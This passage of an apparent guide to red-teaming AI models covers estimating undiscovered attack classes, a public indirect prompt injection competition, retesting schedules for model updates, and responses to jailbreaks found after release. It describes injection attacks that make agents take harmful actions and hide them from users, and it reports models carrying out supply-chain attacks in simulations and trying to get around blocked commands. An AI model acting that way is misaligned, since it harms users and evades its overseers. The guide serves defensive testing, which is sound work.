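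The testers may therefore have missed a quarter of all classes, although each missing class would account for only about one success in 400. Neither estimate reflects severity, and one of the rare classes could be the most harmful.

#### Plot the discoveries

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct classes against the number of successes. The bank's curve might look like this:

| Successful attacks collected | Distinct classes | New classes in the last 100 |
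|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 19 | 19 |
| 200 | 28 | 9 |
| 300 | 34 | 6 |
| 400 | 38 | 4 |

New finds are slowing, which fits the Good–Turing estimate of about three more in the next 100. A straight line would mean that new classes were still appearing at a constant rate. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) reports a nearly straight line for Cantus, a catalogue of chants that has grown since 1993, and concludes that cataloguing has not yet reached diminishing returns.

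The vertical axis has to show the quantity the tester wants to estimate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots a related curve for agents, showing the share of harmful scenarios broken against the number of strategies tried. If that curve flattens, more strategies from the same list would probably break few additional scenarios. The curve doesn't show whether a strategy outside the list would break more.

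#### What software testers learned from ecology

Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing in *STADS*. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software many random inputs to try to make it crash. The "species" are the different paths that inputs take through the code. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week without causing a crash.

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. By then the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and six more days added only about two percentage points.

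The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to when to stop. At the 12-hour mark, about 18 minutes had passed since the last discovery, but at the 24-hour mark only 31 seconds had, even though discoveries had become much rarer by then.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how the method gives an upper limit on the chance of a crash when none has occurred. A first crash would be a new species, so it can't be more likely than finding a new species of any kind. Böhme points out that the limit covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

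Forecasts can also fail when the search adapts. Ten minutes into the example, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method forecast 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had built on its earlier finds to reach new parts of the program. A red team's discovery curve can jump in the same way when the team finds a new trick, even after the curve seems to have flattened.

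In Eriksson's extreme case, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. No one could predict that discovery from earlier catches. Even in better conditions, simple forecasts become unreliable when the next search is much longer than the first, so the bank might reasonably forecast its next 400 successes but not its next 40,000.

#### Compare two testers' finds

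Another method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two searches. Suppose one of the bank's testers finds 20 classes of attack, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the first one's classes, so she probably found about half of all classes, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, leaving about five to find.

The method assumes that the testers search independently. Sharing notes increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate of missed classes too low, while dividing the work reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using capture-recapture on incomplete logs of what AI agents did. In the bank's ten-day exercise, the lists are most useful before the testers exchange notes on day 5, although the searches are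 not fully independent even then because the testers start from different points.

### Forecast failures too rare to see

A refused request is still useful to a tester who can measure how close the model came to answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. They estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to a specified output or by sampling many replies to the query.

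Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of producing a harmful output, and these top probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises. Let *Q*(*n*) be the threshold such that only one query in *n* has a higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same factor. They fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

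In an invented example, the tester measures 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 value of −log *Q* therefore falls from 6 at 100 queries to 4 at 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 tries, although a test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing.

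Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models that are now old, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In one setting, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

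A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts were much better than those from a simpler statistical model, which were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the sample, so the tester should repeat the calculation with different samples.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers, whose past conversations the bank can sample, but it is much less reasonable for attackers, who change their queries when they see what fails. Jones and colleagues did not test the method against such attackers.

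### The Gray Swan competition

The public competition that CAISI helped to analyse shows that these methods are hard to apply to real red-team data. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios tested indirect prompt injection on agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in the final reply.

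Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate per attempt, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked for external filters to be turned off. But other rules made success harder, because attacks usually had to stay hidden and an attempt counted only if the participant submitted it for judging. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing these models under these rules than for setting a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

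#### Why the line kept rising

For every model, the total number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Even the strongest models kept failing under sustained attack, and participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks.

This doesn't show whether the participants were still finding new kinds of attack. Suppose one participant reuses a template, changing a few words each time, and it works on 1% of attempts. She adds about ten successes per 1,000 attempts for as long as she continues. Another participant who invents a new technique for every success could produce the same line.

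The attempts in the competition were far from independent, partly because participants often reused attacks. The organisers removed exact copies used against the same model and scenario, but light rewordings remained. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because participants were reusing an effective strategy that someone had found. About 50 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity.

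To answer the question, the organisers would have to plot distinct classes in the order people found them, and the answer would depend on what counts as a class. The researchers used AI models to label the strategies in each attack and group the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters. They then reduced these to 27 strategies, partly by hand.

With those 27 strategies as the classes, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, because even the rarest appears in about 18 successful attacks. If every distinct text counts as a class, every success against a given model and scenario appears once, and the estimate is 100%. The same data can therefore give any estimate between the two, depending on how the classes are defined. A tester should define her classes before looking at the results, preferably by the weakness each attack exploits, and report the estimate for a finer and a coarser set.

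#### What transferred between models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table gives the figures for the one-way transfer described earlier, from strong models to weaker ones.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | More than 10% |
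| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | More than 10% on each, except Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 25–64% on the more vulnerable models | 0% |

The paper suggests that attacks on strong models exploit deeper weaknesses that many models share. That is plausible, but the choice of scenarios may explain part of the pattern. Only 44 of the rerun attacks were originally made against Claude Opus 4.5. They all came from scenarios where an attack on it had succeeded, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model.

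Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model where they had originally worked, so a single failure on another model is weak evidence that an attack doesn't transfer.

In the reruns' one comparison between generations, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more resistant, but the comparison favours it because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

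### Start new counts after an update

An update changes the population that all these estimates describe. If the bank's testers had collected their 400 successes before the assistant could read email, the 3% estimate would not have covered attacks by email. A new model version can also change how common each attack is, even if the routes stay the same.

The tester should therefore keep separate counts for each version and mark as untested every cell of the grid that the update affects. Old classes are still a useful list of things to try, but old successes shouldn't count towards the new version's estimates until she has repeated them on it.

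She should also publish the numbers behind a clean result. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced models and found only one measurement reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. For the bank, it would be adequate to state that 300 plain typed requests, ten wordings each of 30 ideas, produced no successes on a named version, which gives an upper bound of about 2% on the success rate if the wordings were only weakly correlated. She should add that nobody tried ciphers in emails or images.

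## Decide when an update needs new testing and how much

Developers now release updates faster than experts can test them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page and the documents published there cover nine launches or updates in the GPT-6 family between 3 September and 17 November 2026, about one every nine days. Repeating the bank's ten-day exercise for each would have taken 18 working weeks, but the period lasted only 11. Anthropic published system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 about six weeks apart. According to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

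Testers therefore need a rule for which updates get which tests, one they can apply before anyone knows whether an update did damage.

### Triggers for a new test

The simplest rule is to test every release, but this misses changes that companies make without a release, such as a bug fix or an unannounced change to the model behind an alias. It also spreads a small team's hours too evenly, so testing a reworded system prompt takes time away from testing a new generation of model.

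Another rule is to test when a model reaches a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk and sets out protocols to detect them throughout the model's life. Thresholds direct effort to the most dangerous models. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, it tightened security even for use inside the company.

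But a defence can fail without a jump in capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct step up. In one test, SecureBio asked an agent to evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With the biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused 100% of these requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. A team that waited for a jump in capability before retesting would have skipped this test.

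In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a capability comparison. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic also checked Opus 5 for new concerning alignment properties and found none. This check was necessary because a capability comparison alone can't reveal regressions.

A new input or tool is a good trigger for new testing because it often opens a route for attacks that no old test covers. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for dots, always-on agents that run on the existing model. A rule that called for testing only when the weights changed would have missed them. The trigger fails when nobody thinks of a change as a new tool. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for misaligned actions in its Responses API but not in its older Chat Completions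 API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. A customer who switches between the two therefore gets different safeguards, even though OpenAI hasn't released anything new.

Testers might also retest only when a safeguard changes, but safeguards change more often than their names do. Some of OpenAI's filters are activation classifiers, which monitor patterns inside the model instead of its text. Because these patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one, so every new model version comes with new filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, many cybersecurity and biology queries that the safeguards flag go to less capable models. Updating one of those models would change the answers to some of the riskiest queries even if Fable itself stayed the same.

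Testing at fixed intervals catches problems that no list of changes would reveal, such as those exposed by better attackers or better tests. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, UK AISI published an evaluation in which the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) AISI has also found that measured capability changes when agents can use more computing, so a result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. But testing on a fixed schedule isn't timed to events, so a quarterly test might finish the day before a major update.

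Finally, a newly published attack can make old results obsolete. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This gave anyone relying on an older clean result a reason to test again. But a team that investigates every new paper will have little time left for its own ideas, which matter because criminals don't publish their best attacks. Quickly replaying a published attack is usually enough to decide whether the paper deserves more time.

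The most workable combination is to size each test by the type of change and reserve some testing hours for scheduled tests and for new attacks.

### A schedule in four tiers

The hours in this table are illustrative, for a developer with a small red team. They measure skilled people's time, since computing power is often easier to buy.

| Change | Minimum test | Expert hours |
|---|---|---:|
| System-prompt edit | Regression suite with the old prompt, the new one and none; two hours of free attack | 6 |
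| Filter change | Suite with the filter on and off; harmless requests; fresh attacks on the filter | 24 |
| Retrained snapshot | Full replay with reworded variants; filters-off tests; fresh attacks on the most severe harms | 80 |
| New generation | Fresh search by people and programs on every route; outside testers; a new coverage grid | 320 |

A system-prompt edit is at the bottom because developers can reverse it in minutes. It can still do harm, since the many-shot experiments showed that a few sentences of warning can provide most of a model's defence, and an edit could remove them.

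Testing a filter change takes skilled work because most stored attacks were designed to beat models rather than filters. A retrained snapshot can behave differently on any request, so every old result is in doubt. With a new model generation, the old attacks may also be the wrong ones to try, because a new pretraining run changes which jailbreaks work best.

A new tool or input should get at least 80 hours of testing, the same as a retrained snapshot, even if the weights stay the same, because the tester has to write new attacks for it. Any other update should move up a tier if the suite's results cross a blocking threshold or an experienced tester reports that something feels wrong. The version number shouldn't affect the choice of tier. An early variant of GPT-6.2 had lost nearly all of its refusals on SecureBio's screening task, even though the name makes it sound like a small step from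 GPT-6.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a developer blocks an update only if the attack success rate rises more than three percentage points above the previous version's. Six updates that each add two points will all pass, raising the rate from 5% to 17%. Comparing each update with the last version that had a full test would reveal the rise.

Testers can avoid some of the computation. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This helps with large automated suites, but it doesn't reduce the hours experts spend thinking of new attacks.

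### One quarter for an invented developer

Suppose a developer's red team has 600 expert hours in a 13-week quarter, or about 46 a week. Testing a new model generation takes the first seven weeks. Six smaller updates follow over the remaining six weeks, as customers report problems and product teams add features.

| Week | Update | Expert hours | Left untested |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 7 | New generation | 320 | Most combinations of techniques; very long automated searches |
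| 8 | Shorter system prompt | 6 | Jailbreaks that take days to develop |
| 9 | Looser fraud filter | 24 | Fraud requests hidden in images |
| 10 | Web browsing | 80 | Attacks that combine web pages and images |
| 12 | Retrained snapshot | 80 | Fresh hijacking attacks through web pages |
| 13 | Faster filter | 24 | Languages other than English |
| 13 | System-prompt edit | 6 | Long conversations |
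| Any | Reserve for new attacks | 60 | Attacks that nobody publishes |
| | **Total** | **600** | |

Giving all seven updates the full 320 hours would take 2,240 hours, nearly four times what the team has.

The worst gap in testing comes from the order of two updates. In week 10, the team attacked web browsing on the original weights. In week 12, the developer replaced those weights, and the team replayed its stored hijacking attacks but had no time to develop new ones. By the end of the quarter, nobody had tried new attacks on browsing with the model customers were using, even though the team had recorded tests of both the feature and the model.

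The developer could close this gap by delaying web browsing for two weeks and releasing it with the new snapshot. One combined test might take 120 hours instead of 160, which would free 40 hours for new hijacking attacks. The drawbacks are the delay and, if something breaks, more work to find out which change caused it.

The team should publish a version of the last column with its results. A customer who plans to use the assistant in Portuguese needs to know that nobody tested the new filter in that language.

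### What developers do now

The newest system cards combine replayed and new attacks, much as this schedule recommends for a new generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks it evaluated. Systematic variations of known attacks also produced no successful exploits on a cybersecurity benchmark. But searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that the replay had missed. These got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations.

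One measured part of the automated red-teaming used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, counting only the computing for the model under attack. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outside attackers can't see.

#### Scores against the predecessor

OpenAI tested Astra and two earlier models on the same jailbreak prompts, without production filters. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused.

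| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These differences exaggerate the improvement. Attacker models generated the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to score low, as OpenAI acknowledges. The same selection effect inflated the home scores in the Gemma study. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacker's style.

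Gray Swan made a fairer comparison by running 1,810 selected prompt injections from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The improvement is still large, but Astra remains vulnerable to repeated attempts.

Tests change along with models. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. In September it also revised some alignment tests, including one that checks whether a model tries to get around a blocked command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the revised one. Comparing those scores would suggest a regression, even though the model had not been updated. OpenAI avoided this problem by rerunning Astra on the revised tests.

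#### Who tested which version

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards before release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to produce behaviour that the policies block, and OpenAI then assessed how much of its ability the model kept under the attack. The testers could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own team, which had access to the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks, so the outside testers' failure to find a qualifying one is weaker evidence than it appears.

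SecureBio's two rounds of testing on GPT-6.2 Astra found missing refusals and then confirmed the fix, all within three weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated launch candidates, and a new variant refused every request in the screening test with the biological filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

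Every variant with production safeguards had refused those requests from the start, so someone testing only the complete system would have found nothing wrong. The loss still mattered because an attacker may get past the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

Outside testers don't always get the final version of a model. AISI, for example, has published tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Such results apply to the released model only if the developer changed nothing important afterwards, so a system card should identify the version each outside group tested and list any later changes.

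#### Regressions and smaller updates

Developers sometimes find a regression and release the model anyway. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the Instant version scored lower on a jailbreak test than GPT-5.1 Instant. It attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to an apparent regression on illicit requests, which it planned to investigate for later updates. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall and adjusted two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting this plainly and considers the problem partly mitigated.

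Small updates now get separate safety documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, images and alignment. Its section on safe responses has no heading for agents' actions, although OpenAI reported a test of those actions for the same two models in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the heading again. Leaving a test out may be reasonable if an update doesn't affect tools, but readers can judge that only if the developer explains why it did so.

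### What the rules require when a model changes

The EU, California and New York all impose duties for modified models and leave the developer to judge whether a modification is big enough to trigger them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has the most detailed rules on when an update needs a new risk assessment. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, and developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each one. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. If the reason is a deliberate change by the developer, the developer must finish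 the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. It sets no measure of "materially", so a developer who decides that the old case still holds for a retrained snapshot has no duty to redo the assessment.

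California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

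That arrangement at least makes the criterion public, so an outsider can check whether the company follows it. But the law requires disclosure without requiring any particular test. It also defines catastrophic risk to cover only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An update that made the bank's assistant leak customer records would fall far below those thresholds.

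New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, and both require developers to report on substantially modified models, so it leaves the same question open.

The US government's arrangement for early access is harder to assess. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that one exists in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request, which shows how much influence the government can have.

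In early November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release details of the framework, so the public can't tell whether a retrained snapshot counts as a new model. If every update required a full 30-day window, about three updates would be waiting at any time at OpenAI's autumn pace.

### Should every update get the full test?

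Safety is one reason not to fully retest every update. Many updates fix weaknesses, and customers stay exposed until the fix is released. The invented developer would need seven weeks to give a filter repair the full 320 hours of testing, compared with a few days for the 24-hour test. Full retesting would also occupy the people best able to find new attacks, mostly with changes that turn out to be harmless.

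The argument against light testing is that the company deciding which changes are minor also has a launch date to meet. In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Fortune reported this alongside a dispute over Google's promise to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert warned that reporting once per family might leave out versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI has since published separate documents for specialised versions, including the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for its life-sciences model. But no outside body decides what counts as a model family or a frontier model.

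The disagreement depends largely on whether a short test can find serious damage. The evidence suggests that it can, if the testers check for the right problem. SecureBio already had the right test and could switch the filters off, so it needed only four days to discover that GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals had disappeared. A short replay on its own is much less reliable, as CAISI's hijacking test showed.

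Light testing is therefore defensible for most updates if some requirements don't depend on the developer's judgement. Any change to the weights should get some new attacks and a test with the filters off, whatever the developer calls the update. The developer should write down its criteria for each tier before the quarter begins, and publish the tier it assigned to each update with the reason. An outside tester who disagrees that an update is minor can then ask for access and attack it.

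## Handle attacks found after release

Some attacks are found only after release, however good the tests are. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to quickly shut down any that worked. To respond quickly, a company needs to have agreed on a procedure before the first report arrives.

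### How developers learn of an attack

A developer can search its traffic for attacks only if it keeps the traffic. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Anthropic also reports that outside red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI found vulnerabilities in its filters both before and after deployment.

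A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws they find. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants get free access to the live model and filters. An earlier round, which tested safeguards before their release, paid up to $15,000. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a separate programme takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks.

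Participants in the biological programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This secrecy keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but it also prevents other companies from testing their own systems against those attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives bounty results for four filter systems. Participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least six answers with half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

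| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last improvement could easily be luck, because at the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about half the time. A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that others find. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

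### Reproduce the attack and look for variants

Suppose a security researcher tells the bank in the earlier example that she emailed its assistant a document and received another customer's account details in reply. The bank turns off the assistant's outgoing email immediately, before anyone understands the attack, because it can reverse that step in minutes.

The bank's tester then has to reproduce the attack. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security bugs doesn't pay for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the bug. With an AI system, even a detailed report may not be enough, because the same input can get different replies and the system may have changed since the attack. The tester asks for the full input and the time the researcher sent it, looks up which model version and settings were live then, and tries the attack on both that system and the current one.

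A few failed attempts to reproduce an attack don't show that the report was wrong, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

In this case the attack works in 12 of 20 tries. The tester searches the logs for similar emails to check whether someone has already used the attack against customers. She then writes 50 variants with different wording, file types and requests, and 32 of them work. She gives the developers 25 of the 50 variants and keeps the other 25 secret to test the fix.

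She also has to decide how urgent the problem is. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4. The first consideration is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, the score is 0 and the assessment stops. Staff can raise a calculated score, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

A jailbreak's score can also change over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores 0. The bank needs a different scale, because a leak of customer records does harm whether or not other tools could have caused it.

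### Choose a fix

The times in this table are rough estimates for a system that the company runs itself.

| Fix | Time needed | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the feature | Customers lose the feature |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Mostly attacks like the reported one, and only where the prompt is in use | Unrelated behaviour may change |
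| Change a filter | Hours to weeks | Attacks that resemble the filter's examples | The filter blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Possibly the underlying weakness | Any other defence may weaken |
| Withdraw the version | Hours | Every attack on that version | Everyone loses the service or returns to an older version |

The fastest fixes are either narrow or disruptive, so companies often use two, one after the other. When a GPT-4o update turned out to be sycophantic, OpenAI first edited the system prompt and then restored the previous version. Restoring an older version also brings back its weaknesses, so the company should keep that version's test results.

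Users need to know when a model is restricted. In June 2026, Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits also make red-team results unreliable, because a tester may conclude that a model lacks an ability that the developer has only restricted.

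### Rapid response from one example

Filters suit urgent fixes because developers can retrain them without changing the model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how few examples of a new attack a filter needs to learn to block it. They tested six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts, ciphers and gradual persuasion over several turns, on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that checked prompts.

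For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers started with one or more successful examples. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times to write similar attacks with other harmful requests, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. They used the results to build five defences, which they tested on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions, such as attacks using a different cipher.

Retraining the filter worked best. Given one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. Without the generated examples, the retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks across both sets, compared with 1.3% with all of them. Search patterns written by a language model also stopped most familiar attacks but did much worse on altered ones.

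The retrained filter blocked harmless requests only slightly more often. The test may understate this increase, because its harmless requests came from the same public collection as those used in training. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who could probe the new filter might get past it more often. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it.

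This approach also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and that the first few successes do little harm. This is reasonable when an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but not when a single reply is enough to cause a disaster.

Three of the researchers later worked on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which aimed to build a filter that was accurate enough and used little enough compute for everyday use. An earlier version had refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the newest refused 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, trained in June 2026, is a public example of a fast repair, although the repair took about two weeks and Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the training examples.

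### Test the fix as an update

A fix changes the deployed system, so it can create a new weakness. Suppose the bank's developers use the 25 variants they received to retrain the filter that reads incoming email.

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported attack, successes in 20 tries | 12 | 0 |
| Variants the developers saw, successes of 25 | 17 | 0 |
| Variants kept secret, successes of 25 | 15 | 6 |
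| Regression suite, successes of 400 | 17 | 20 |
| Harmless emails blocked, of 500 | 2 | 19 |

Six of the secret variants still work, so the fix is incomplete, even though the first two rows suggest otherwise. The filter has learned only part of the pattern, so outgoing email should stay off. The developers could add a check in ordinary code that blocks any outgoing message containing an account number that doesn't belong to the recipient. The check wouldn't depend on how the attacker worded the email, but it would miss leaks that contain no account number.

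The three extra successes in the regression suite may be chance, but a filter change can also cause them. A filter gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. If retraining raises the scores of harmless messages, the developers may raise the threshold to keep complaints down, and an old attack that scored just above the previous threshold will get through. The tester should check which attacks' results changed before she accepts the fix.

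The bank can estimate the effect on customers by running the new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic ran its newest filters this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, which is how it got the 0.05% figure. An urgent fix can't wait that long, but even a day of traffic would show whether the filter would block one harmless email in 25.

Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the infrastructure around a filter can act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect filter can't stop an attack if, for example, the mobile app sends messages by a route that bypasses it. The bank's tester should therefore repeat the attack from a customer's account through every app that reaches the assistant, as well as testing the filter by itself.

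They also found that people still had to attack the system periodically. Automated tests let them improve the filters quickly, but a team that relies only on automated tests may end up with filters that work only on those tests.

### Tell the people who need to know

The bank should tell the researcher what it found and inform any customer whose details leaked. If the attack exploits the model itself, the bank should also tell the model's developer, because the developer's other customers may be exposed. Slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between continually sharing safety knowledge and formally notifying an authority. The bank may have to do both, on different schedules.

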